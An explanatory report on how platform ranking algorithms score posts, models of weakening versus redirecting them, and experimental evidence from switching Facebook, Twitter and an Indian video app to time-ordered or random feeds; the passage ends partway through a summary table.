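# What happened when online platforms weakened or redirected their ranking algorithms, and what it implies for limits on AI

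## How ranking algorithms work and how they can be limited

Social media and video platforms hold far more material than anyone could look at, so they use ranking algorithms to decide what each user sees. A ranking algorithm scores the items available to a user and sorts them by score. On most large platforms, the score depends mainly on predicted engagement, such as how likely the user is to click, like or comment on an item, or how long they are likely to watch it. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (now X), LinkedIn and Reddit all adopted this kind of ranking after starting with something simpler, often showing the newest items first.

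Several platforms have since weakened their ranking algorithms or redirected them toward another goal, and some laws now require platforms to let users opt out. Companies tested many of these changes on randomly chosen users, so there is evidence of their benefits to users and their drawbacks. This evidence is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where developers and governments are considering capability limits, which deliberately restrict how strongly, on what, or how widely an AI system may act in order to reduce risk.

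### From candidate to screen

X is the easiest platform to follow because it publishes much of its ranking code. The code's documentation describes the ranking stages (X, 2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the company added the working weights on 13 August 2026. Most of the numbers here come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that release.

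Suppose a user follows an account that has just posted a photograph. When the user opens the app, the photograph joins a pool of a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. Others come from a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

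For each remaining post, a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost, click, mute the author or report the post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen such predictions, and JOPR counted about sixty in the August release. Facebook works in much the same way. Its owner, Meta, describes more than 100 prediction models, including one that estimates whether the user would call a post worth their time.

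The value function turns the predictions into a single score. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

The table shows how this works using three of X's August weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The probabilities are invented, and both posts come from accounts the user follows.

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
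|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.002 = 0.148 |
| Political jibe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.030 + 0.250 − 0.117 = 0.163 |

The jibe ranks above the photograph, even though the user is three times as likely to like the photograph and fifty times as likely to report the jibe. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one person's reading of the public code, the weight on a like had reached 0.708 by early December 2026. Using that weight and changing nothing else about the user or the predictions puts the photograph first, with a score of 0.189 to the jibe's 0.175.

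JOPR explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities of actions such as liking or reporting a post, and that the formula doesn't count likes or reports already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large negative weight to affect the score.

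Platforms change these weights often. According to figures in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a reply on Twitter in 2023 counted 27 times as much as a retweet and 54 times as much as a like. In August 2026 a reply counted 10 times as much as a like. By Mick's account, the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that when Twitter first released its code, it had to publish the weights separately because engineers adjusted them too often to keep them in the code. He judged the weights the most important part of the release. Anyone who wants to limit a ranking algorithm, or check that a limit is still in place, has to keep monitoring a short list of weights,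 since they may change from month to month.

X then adjusts the weighted sum. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and a third by 0.4375, with a floor of 0.25, so that one account cannot fill the screen. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Had the jibe come from such an account, its score would have dropped to 0.122, below the photograph's. X also penalizes posts that resemble each other. It then picks the top 50 and filters out spam, gore and deleted posts, with stricter rules for accounts the user does not follow. Thirty-five posts reach the feed, and the ad system may reorder them to keep advertisements away from unsuitable posts.

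These multipliers don't translate directly into reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this didn't necessarily mean two to four times the reach. More views bring more engagement, which feeds into later predictions, so the actual gain could be smaller or larger. Only Twitter could know how much reach the multiplier added, provided it had tested this.

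### What a platform maximizes

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four things people may mean when they say that platforms "maximize engagement". The paper followed a workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The direction of a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
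| Holdout goal | A team's results over 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily users, views and quality from a group without the new features |
| Launch test | Whether one change ships, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks, views and quality |
| Value function | Which post goes on top right now | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Some public arguments about platforms confuse a company's goal with the value function it uses to rank posts. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), co-written by members of Instagram's policy staff, denies that Instagram ranks posts to keep people in the app as long as possible and gives its goal as "user value". *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes the core of nearly every platform's ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement. Both can be right, since the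 first describes the goal and the second the value function. But a company needs a numerical measure to test a change before launch, and "user value" has no agreed unit.

According to Cunningham, executives care most about retention, or how often users choose to come back, usually measured by daily or monthly active users. They would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. But retention describes a person's behavior over months, while the value function has to choose between two posts in an instant. Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a longer Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that there is no good way to trace such a small choice to its long-term result. Engagement, by contrast, gives feedback on every post. It is also a reasonable proxy for retention, because in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds return more often than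 users with time-ordered ones.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can tune the weights directly for retention, but only roughly. Each combination of weights would need its own large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few. Data from ordinary use is plentiful but misleading, since people who comment a lot differ from other people in ways that also affect whether they return. Platforms also have a separate reason to want engagement, because one user's comment gives another user a reason to open the app.

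The proxy fails when a post's appeal doesn't match its worth. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill shops with attractive but bland apples. Clickbait gets clicks but drives people away over time, so a platform can benefit from suppressing it. By contrast, Cunningham finds that what platforms call sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, often draws engagement and also keeps people coming back, so platforms tend to lose users when they suppress it. Part of the evidence is insiders' experience and leaked documents, which outsiders can only partly check. If this distinction between clickbait and sensitive content holds, how much a limit hurts a platform depends heavily on what it removes.

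### Five kinds of limit

A limit can weaken a ranking algorithm, so that it selects less strongly for its existing goal, or redirect it, so that it selects just as strongly for something else.

The simplest way to weaken personalized ranking is to remove it, usually by switching to a time-ordered feed, which shows the newest posts first. In platform experiments, these feeds usually keep some quality filters and diversity rules, while the normal feed ranks posts on many factors besides engagement. Switching to time order can therefore remove penalties on bad content along with predictions of clicks, so an experiment on the switch measures the combined effect of several changes.

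A platform can instead redirect the ranking by changing its objective. YouTube did this in 2012 when it moved from clicks to watch time, and Facebook did it in 2018 with "meaningful social interactions", which gave extra weight to comments, shares and reactions between people. Such a change alters only which actions the system predicts or how much weight each one gets, and leaves its ability to predict intact.

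Demotion lowers the score of a class of items without removing them. It also redirects the ranking in a narrow way, by selecting against one kind of post and treating everything else as before. A 20% penalty on the political jibe would lower its score from 0.163 to 0.130 and put the photograph back on top. A platform cannot tell from the size of a penalty how much it will reduce a post's total audience, because the effect can be far out of proportion. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network by resharing. Making each user 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely reduced its reach tenfold, because the chain of resharing died out early. The exact figures depend on the simulated network.

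Caps on volume or time limit how much the ranking can deliver, such as the number of notifications a day, the minutes of use, or the repeats of the same kind of item. They are a form of weakening because they reduce the ranking's total influence on the user, but they don't make it less selective. A platform that sends three notifications instead of ten will normally send the three with the highest scores, so the average notification becomes harder to ignore.

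The last kind lets users opt out. Facebook has a tab that shows the newest posts first, and buttons for seeing more or less of something. Choosing time order weakens the ranking and choosing topics redirects it, but only for the people who use these controls. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users do.

### How companies measure the results

Four outcomes matter for judging a limit: user welfare, harmful exposure, engagement and revenue.

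Engagement is the easiest to measure, since the platform logs every action. Revenue is also easy for the company to count, but outsiders often have to infer it from time spent. This gives only a rough estimate, because advertising income also depends on the number of ads per minute and the price of each ad.

Harmful exposure usually means the share of views that go to posts a classifier or paid rater has marked as harmful. That share and the total number of harmful views can move in opposite directions. If a change cuts viewing by 20% and raises the harmful share by a tenth, harmful views fall by 12%. Classifiers also miss context, such as the history between a harasser and a target, so Meta has run surveys asking users what they experienced in the past seven days.

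User welfare is the hardest to measure, and engagement is a poor substitute for it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. Platforms therefore also use item-level surveys, in which a small random sample of users answers a question about one post, such as "was this worth your time?", and a model predicts everyone else's answers. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording. For example, people answer "does this post make you angry?" differently from "would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, they mostly choose 4 or 5. Cunningham reports that companies tend to pick the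 wording whose answers best match their existing quality scores, so the results are weak evidence that users share the company's idea of quality.

User-level surveys ask about satisfaction, mood or life in general. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A simple experiment needs roughly 6,300 respondents per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD reliably, and about 157,000 per group to detect one of 0.01 SD. Averages can also hide concentrated effects, because a 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest.

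To measure slower effects, companies use holdouts, random groups of users who stay on an older or different version for months or years. Twitter kept about 1% of its users on a time-ordered feed from 2016. Because these users are chosen at random, a lasting difference between them and other users comes from the ranking.

### What a user-level experiment cannot see

That logic holds only for effects confined to the individual user. Effects on creators are the clearest exception. If 1% of users get a different ranking, creators still write for the other 99%, and both groups see posts shaped by the old incentives. Those incentives are strong. Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. On X, where a predicted reply has ten times the August weight of a like, some accounts write posts designed to draw replies. In November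 2026 the company added labels for such posts, meant to remove the credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on. A small test of a lower reply weight would have shown how readers respond when existing posts of this kind are ranked differently, but not what happens once writing them no longer brings accounts more attention.

Effects that spread between friends are another exception. Suppose a time-ordered feed makes a user post 10% less, and every 10% drop in friends' posting lowers the user's own by a further 5%. In a small test, nearly all of a user's friends still have the old feed, so the measured drop is about 10%. After a full launch, the friends post less too, and the total drop x satisfies x = 10% + 0.5x, which gives 20%. These numbers are made up, but Cunningham expects experiments to underestimate the effect of engagement-ranked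 feeds on retention in the same way. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues caution that null results on well-being or polarization don't prove that platforms have no effect on them.

The remaining problem is that a two-week launch test measures the immediate response to a change but misses habits and reputations that take longer to form. Facebook once removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were slightly more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active.

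## A simple model of weakening and redirecting a ranking

Facebook's experiment with removing quality terms suggests that some posts attract engagement without giving people a reason to return. Tom Cunningham's statistical model of this mismatch helps explain why weakening a ranking algorithm can have very different effects from redirecting it.

### The model

Cunningham describes every post by several attributes, four of which matter here:

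- **Engagement (e)** is the user's predicted engagement with the post.
- **Quality (q)** is an objective rating, based for example on whether the headline is misleading or the linked site is full of ads.
- **Sensitivity (s)** is how likely the post is to offend or harm.
- **Retentiveness (r)** is how much seeing the post adds to the user's long-term retention.

A platform can estimate the first three at least roughly, but it has to infer retentiveness from experiments. Engagement data can be misleading about retentiveness. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), several shallow kinds of engagement seemed to predict lasting activity, but were associated with less of it once the analysis controlled for how many items users had seen.

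The model assumes that the attributes follow a joint normal distribution, so that each has a bell curve and correlations fully describe how they move together. Here each attribute has an average of 0 across all available posts and a standard deviation of 1. If the platform shows a fixed share of posts, those with the highest scores, the average of any attribute x among them is

average x = i × covariance(x, score) ÷ SD(score)

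The selection intensity, i, depends only on the share of posts shown. It is 1.755 for the top 10%, according to the table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*.

*Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) derives this result and shows that the possible averages of two attributes trace an ellipse. The platform's choice of weights affects the results a great deal when the attributes are negatively correlated, but only a little when they are positively correlated. Cunningham's simulations with other distributions gave roughly egg-shaped curves, so assuming a normal distribution is probably not the model's main weakness.

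### Why quality can earn weight

Engagement-ranked feeds retain more users than unranked ones, so Cunningham infers that engagement and retentiveness are positively correlated. Quality is more puzzling, because it often correlates negatively with engagement, yet giving it weight often raises retention. The model resolves this with a formula for the expected retentiveness of a post whose engagement and quality are known:

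E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] ÷ (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and retentiveness, ρ_q is that between quality and retentiveness, and γ is that between engagement and quality. Quality has a positive weight whenever ρ_q is greater than γρₑ. If γ is negative and ρₑ is positive, that threshold is below zero, so quality can have a positive weight even if it is uncorrelated with retentiveness.

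The reason is that engagement reflects both lasting appeal and bait, and quality helps to separate them. If two headlines have the same predicted clicks and one is misleading, exaggeration probably accounts for more of the misleading one's clicks.

Suppose ρₑ = 0.4, ρ_q = 0.1 and γ = −0.3. The formula gives engagement a weight of 0.47 and quality a weight of 0.24. Showing the top 10% of posts by this score, instead of the top 10% by engagement alone, raises the average retentiveness of the posts shown by 15% and moves their average quality from 0.53 SD below that of all available posts to 0.38 SD above. It also lowers their average engagement by 13%, so the change would look like a failure in a short test that measured only engagement.

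### Weakening compared with a targeted penalty

Sensitive content is a harder case, because it often draws engagement and brings people back. Suppose, for illustration, that engagement has a correlation of 0.4 with retentiveness and 0.3 with sensitivity, and that sensitivity has a correlation of 0.2 with retentiveness. The platform again shows the top 10% of posts.

| Ranking | Average retentiveness | Average sensitivity |
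|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| e plus noise that halves the selection | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| e − 0.155s | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| e − 0.3s | 0.63 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement gives an average retentiveness of 1.755 × 0.4 = 0.70 and an average sensitivity of 1.755 × 0.3 = 0.53. The platform could halve both by adding a random number to each score, with an SD about 1.7 times that of engagement, or by showing the top 45% of posts instead of the top 10%. Weakening the ranking in either way reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion. To remove all the excess sensitivity this way, the platform would have to show posts at random and give up the whole retention gain.

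Unlike noise, a penalty reduces sensitivity by a much larger proportion than retentiveness. With the score e − 0.3s, the covariance between sensitivity and the score is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the feed still contains harmful posts but is no more sensitive on average than the pool it draws on. The covariance between retentiveness and the score is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the score's SD is √0.91, or about 0.954. Average retentiveness is therefore 1.755 × 0.34 ÷ 0.954 = 0.63, about 11% less than without the penalty. The smaller penalty in the table cuts sensitivity as much as the noise does, but it loses about 4% of the retention gain, while the noise loses half.

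The 11% depends heavily on the assumed correlation between sensitivity and retentiveness. Cunningham lists this correlation as zero in his table of signs, but in the text he infers a positive one from experiments in which demoting sensitive content hurt retention. The 0.3 penalty would raise retentiveness by 5% if the correlation were zero, but lower it by 27% if it were 0.4. Redirecting therefore avoids a large loss of retentiveness only if the harmful material isn't a large part of what brings people back.

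Real limits also don't fit the table exactly. A time-ordered feed, for example, may also lack quality penalties, and the share of low-quality content rose in some tests of such feeds.

### When harm is hard to measure

The example assumes that the platform knows each post's sensitivity, but in practice it has a classifier that estimates it. Suppose the classifier's score has a correlation of 0.5 with true sensitivity, and its errors are unrelated to engagement or retentiveness. The platform then needs a penalty of 0.6 to remove the excess sensitivity, and the retention loss doubles to 22%. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If the classifier's correlation were that low, the loss would be 51%. This is the same loss as with the noise, but the penalty removes all of the excess sensitivity and the noise removes only half.

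In Cunningham's model, a more accurate classifier widens the range of outcomes a platform can reach, so better measurement can greatly reduce what the platform gives up to meet a limit. He also expects a change in company goals to work mainly by moving staff between teams, and less by reweighting within each team's existing product.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies how much weight a ranking should give a noisy signal. In its model, if creators don't adapt, the best weight for users is proportional to how well a behavior reflects what users value, divided by the variance of the prediction error. A like may reflect what a user values better than a click does and still need less weight, if the platform has too few likes to predict them well. The paper applies the method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights also reduced misinformation,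 which the method had not targeted.

The correlations are easy to get wrong. Cunningham warns that a platform may see a negative correlation among the posts it shows even if none exists among all available posts. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated, and the platform shows the top 10% of posts by their sum. A post that is low on one must then be high on the other to be shown, and the correlation among the posts shown is about −0.71. To estimate the real relationship, the platform needs data on posts that its ranking would normally hide.

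### When creators and algorithms adapt

Cunningham's model assumes a fixed pool of posts, but creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. How much this hurts users depends on what creators can change. In the model by Milli and colleagues, two creators compete for first place and can make their posts more engaging but not more valuable. Both put in the same effort, so neither gains an advantage. The user is no worse off, but the creators' effort is wasted.

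*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much real quality to put into a post and how much to rely on tricks such as clickbait. In the simplest case, creators use tricks to win the ranking and add only enough quality to stop users from leaving. Users can then end up worse off than with random recommendations, which give creators no reason to use tricks. Posts with more tricks also have higher quality in the model, so penalizing tricks may penalize some of the better posts.

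Their evidence for that last point is thin. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, the correlation between how angry a tweet's author seemed and how many likes the tweet had was 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the time-ordered one. But Immorlica and colleagues used likes as a proxy for quality. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only show that angry tweets attract likes.

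*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how correlations change, using a simulation. One language model ranked documents, another repeatedly rewrote some of the lower-ranked ones to resemble the winners, and a third judged quality. Over 20 rounds, the correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality fell in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. In the web-search documents it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. In three areas, the researchers also ran a version with randomly chosen rewriting targets, and the correlation fell much less or rose slightly. Average quality hardly changed in several areas, so the ranking became a worse guide to quality without the documents necessarily getting worse. A penalty tuned to today's correlations would need regular retuning, though human creators may adapt faster or slower than the simulated ones.

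The ranking algorithm can adapt too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which had shown some users less celebrity content than they wanted and recommended more after they responded to the reminders. In terms of Cunningham's model, the intervention changed the predicted engagement that it was supposed to counteract.

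### What averages hide

Suppose the correlation of 0.3 between engagement and sensitivity is an average of 0.75 for one user in ten and 0.25 for everyone else. The penalty of 0.3 still brings average sensitivity across all users close to zero, at 0.02, so a platform that looked only at that average would conclude it had solved the problem. But for the vulnerable tenth of users, average sensitivity falls only from 1.32 to 0.99.

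This calculation gives every user equal weight, but Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users and items often accounts for most engagement. If the users most drawn to harmful posts also spend the most time on the platform, they see even more of those posts than the averages suggest. The model leaves this out because it keeps the number of posts shown the same under every ranking.

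### When users act against their own wishes

So far, the model has used retentiveness as a stand-in for benefit. Retentiveness clearly benefits the platform, but people can keep returning to something that does them little good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl after seeing a guest empty it. That is fine if the bowl held salad, but if it held chips, the guest would rather the host took it away.

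In their model, a user has a reflective side, whose wishes count as the user's real preferences, and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability c. Separately, each item has a probability m of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user automatically continues. They call m "moreishness". Items are worth v to the user until the reflective side has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Every item also uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average:

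welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − c) − mW ÷ (1 − m)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − c) + m ÷ (1 − m)

The user can foresee all this and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and c = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness (m) | Session length | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions triple in length while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. This happens even if the platform wants to help users but mistakes what they do for what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that this mistake is built into the data,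 because clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

In this model, reducing moreishness from 0.75 to 0.5 would shorten sessions by 40% and triple the user's welfare. But a platform could also shorten sessions by making its content worse, so you can't tell from session length alone whether users are better off. Maximizing engagement does come close to maximizing welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

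Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which situation a platform is in. It can ask users how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It can prompt users to take a break and see whether many leave immediately. It can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer active users, since people with better things to do will quit first.

Users can try to correct the algorithm themselves by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such users as giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the rest end up following the algorithm's goal. If users can signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click, they don't need to look nearly as far ahead.

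## Replacing personalized ranking with time order

Several platforms have tested showing a random group of users the newest posts first instead of using personalized ranking. Academics have paid users of X to make the same switch, and one Indian platform showed people randomly chosen posts. People generally used the platforms less without personalized ranking. Under the simple model of weakening, the amount of harmful material they saw should have fallen by about the same proportion, but this happened in only some of the tests.

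### Effects on use

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off most of the News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. The researcher's report later leaked, and published accounts disagree about whether these users spent more time on Facebook or less. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote that users scrolled for longer to find something interesting, saw more ads and hid 50% more posts. Techdirt concluded that they spent more time on the site. Cunningham, who summarizes the test in more detail, reports that time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling steadily.

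The two accounts are compatible if scrolling is only part of what people do on Facebook. Someone can scroll past more posts, and therefore more ads, while spending less time reading, watching and commenting. Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions fell by about 20%. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of an unnamed social media company describes an internal test, possibly the same one, in which users without ranking scrolled past more stories but spent less time on the platform. Total time on Facebook therefore probably fell, and Techdirt seems to have read too much into the extra scrolling.

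Ten days was too short to show the full effect. Andrew Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, ran a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. They published it in *Science* in 2023. The team recruited about 40,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). The report also wrongly says that time-ordered feeds cut the time people spent by about half. Cunningham and colleagues give average reductions of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

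The results from 2018 and 2020 don't necessarily conflict. If the 2018 decline had continued in a straight line, the average reduction over three months would have been about 13.5%.

Twitter's holdout covers a much longer period. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) uses data from November 2021, about five years into the experiment. Users with the time-ordered feed still saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked one.

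When a feed switches to time order, people are more likely to spend less time on the platform than to leave it. Cunningham reports that in platform experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% more daily active users in the long run than time-ordered ones, and 10–99% more time spent.

Klepper (2023), in *‘It’s not simple’*, reports that people who lost the ranked feed in the 2020 experiment spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. A fall in use of one platform therefore overstates the fall in total screen time.

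### Why time order can increase harmful exposure

Users in Twitter's time-ordered group saw fewer posts, but "marginally abusive" posts made up about 8% more of what they saw. These are posts, such as insults and targeted cursing, that don't break the platform's rules. Posts that did break the rules had little effect on the comparison, because Twitter removed or hid them in the same way for both groups, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

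The 2020 experiment found a much larger increase in untrustworthy content, whose share of views rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The share of political content rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, and the share of political news on Facebook rose by 40%. But Facebook users also saw less uncivil content, fewer posts with slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

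These mixed results make sense if a ranking algorithm both promotes and suppresses harmful material. Uncivil posts often attract replies, so a feed that ignores predicted engagement may show fewer of them. Misleading posts may attract engagement too, but Facebook's ranking also penalized many kinds of low-quality content. Time order removes both the boost from engagement and the penalties, so it would show more misleading posts only if the penalties had outweighed the boost.

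In the 2018 test, users saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher explained that Facebook normally reduced the distribution of such posts "massively" because of constant complaints about their quality. The test removed this penalty but kept Facebook's diversity rules and its integrity rules, which limit harmful content. It also kept "comment-bumping", which moves a post back up the feed when someone comments on it. The remaining rules weren't enough to limit the unwanted posts.

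Time order also favors accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows 100 friends who each post every other day and five brands that each post ten times a day. Each group produces 50 posts a day, so the five brands fill half the feed. A personalized ranking would show fewer of the brands' posts if the user usually ignored them.

X provides some evidence that time order favors frequent posters. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each participant would see in each type of feed. News organizations supplied about 27% of the posts in the time-ordered feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. Posting frequency doesn't explain all of that difference, because X's algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. More news also isn't necessarily harmful, since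 favoring frequent posters increases harm only if the accounts that post most are also worse than average.

### The dispute over the 2020 comparison

The effect of time order also depends on the ranking it replaces. In the 2018 test, Facebook users with a mostly time-ordered feed saw 15% fewer political posts, and Cunningham thinks the political share of their feeds also fell. In the 2020 test, the political share rose. Facebook changed its ranking repeatedly between the two tests and made further changes during the second.

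*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that emergency measures Meta introduced around the election distorted the 2020 experiment's results. Some of the 63 measures made untrustworthy news less visible in the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues used that feed as their comparison but didn't report the measures. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly tested a temporary version of it.

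Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem using a separate Meta dataset that records views of links. They classified more than a thousand news sources by reliability and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year around the experiment.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. If the time-ordered share is set at 100, the ranked share was 59.1, so time order raised the share by about 69%. Suppose that the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were active throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked share would have been roughly 78 (59.1 ÷ 0.76), and time order would have raised it by about 29%.

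On these assumptions, the emergency measures explain more than half of the increase, but not all of it. The true correction may well be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop and Facebook withdrew several measures in late November and early December, as Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*. It could also be larger if Facebook introduced important measures before the drop. A leaked congressional memo gives dates for only 12 of the 63 measures.

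Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge other uncertainties. They rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. A surge in election misinformation could also have affected the estimated drop.

Guess and colleagues stand by their methods and results, according to Jackson. They point out that they had warned the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their original paper also said that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This fairly defends the experiment as a comparison with the feed Facebook used at the time, but it doesn't show how time order would compare with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

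The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which guards against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. But Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm. Outside researchers who test a limit on a ranking algorithm therefore need a record of what the company changed during the study, or they can't be sure which version of the algorithm they compared the limit with.

### Random posts in India

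A time-ordered feed still reflects a user's earlier choices about whom to follow. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied a more complete break with personalization on TipTop, the paper's pseudonym for a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. Its users mostly look at posts from influencers and rarely follow one another.

From February to December 2023, TipTop replaced personalized recommendations with random ones for about 2 million users. Another 6 million formed the control group. The users didn't know about the test, so they couldn't have acted to please the researcher, and the sample wasn't limited to volunteers. Kalra analyzed about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version, and the main results cover the first month.

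For users in the treatment group, the platform replaced the list of numbers representing each user's tastes with random numbers close to the control group's average. Their feeds no longer depended on their own past behavior and resembled what an average user might see, rather than a completely random selection from everything on the platform.

Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective software gave its text a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The control group saw an average of 19 toxic posts in the month, and the treatment group saw 27% fewer. Time on the platform fell by 35%, from nearly seven hours to about four and a half. The two declines are fairly close in size, as the simple model predicts when a platform adds noise to its ranking.

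Users viewed only 14% fewer posts, so they spent about a quarter less time on each one. People skip more of a feed when it fits their interests poorly. The result resembles the Facebook test, in which people seem to have scrolled more while spending less time overall.

Removing personalization reduced toxic posts on average, but it increased them for users who had previously seen the fewest, because it moved everyone toward the average feed. Kalra divided users into five groups by how much toxic content they had seen before the experiment. In the group with the most, control users saw 38 toxic posts in the month and treated users saw 49% fewer. In the group with the least, control users saw 10 and treated users saw 13.

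Users with the most toxic feeds also reduced their viewing the most, by 23%. In a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of their exposure to toxic content may have moved there.

Sharing changed less than viewing. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes influence what they share much more than the feed does. In the paper's model, which relies on assumptions about why people share, seeing 1% fewer toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. Treated users also searched more often, but searches accounted for only 0.01% of the posts they viewed, too few to explain much of the result.

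### Harmful share and harmful total

Separating the share of harmful posts from their total number resolves much of the apparent conflict between the test results on whether removing personalized ranking reduces harm. The table combines the reported results with simple calculations. The totals for Facebook and Instagram assume that views fell by the same percentage as time spent.

| Test | Harmful material | Change in use | Change in harmful share | Change in harmful total |
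|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Marginally abusive posts | −38% | +8% | −33% |
| Facebook, 2020 | Untrustworthy content | −20% | +70% | +36% |
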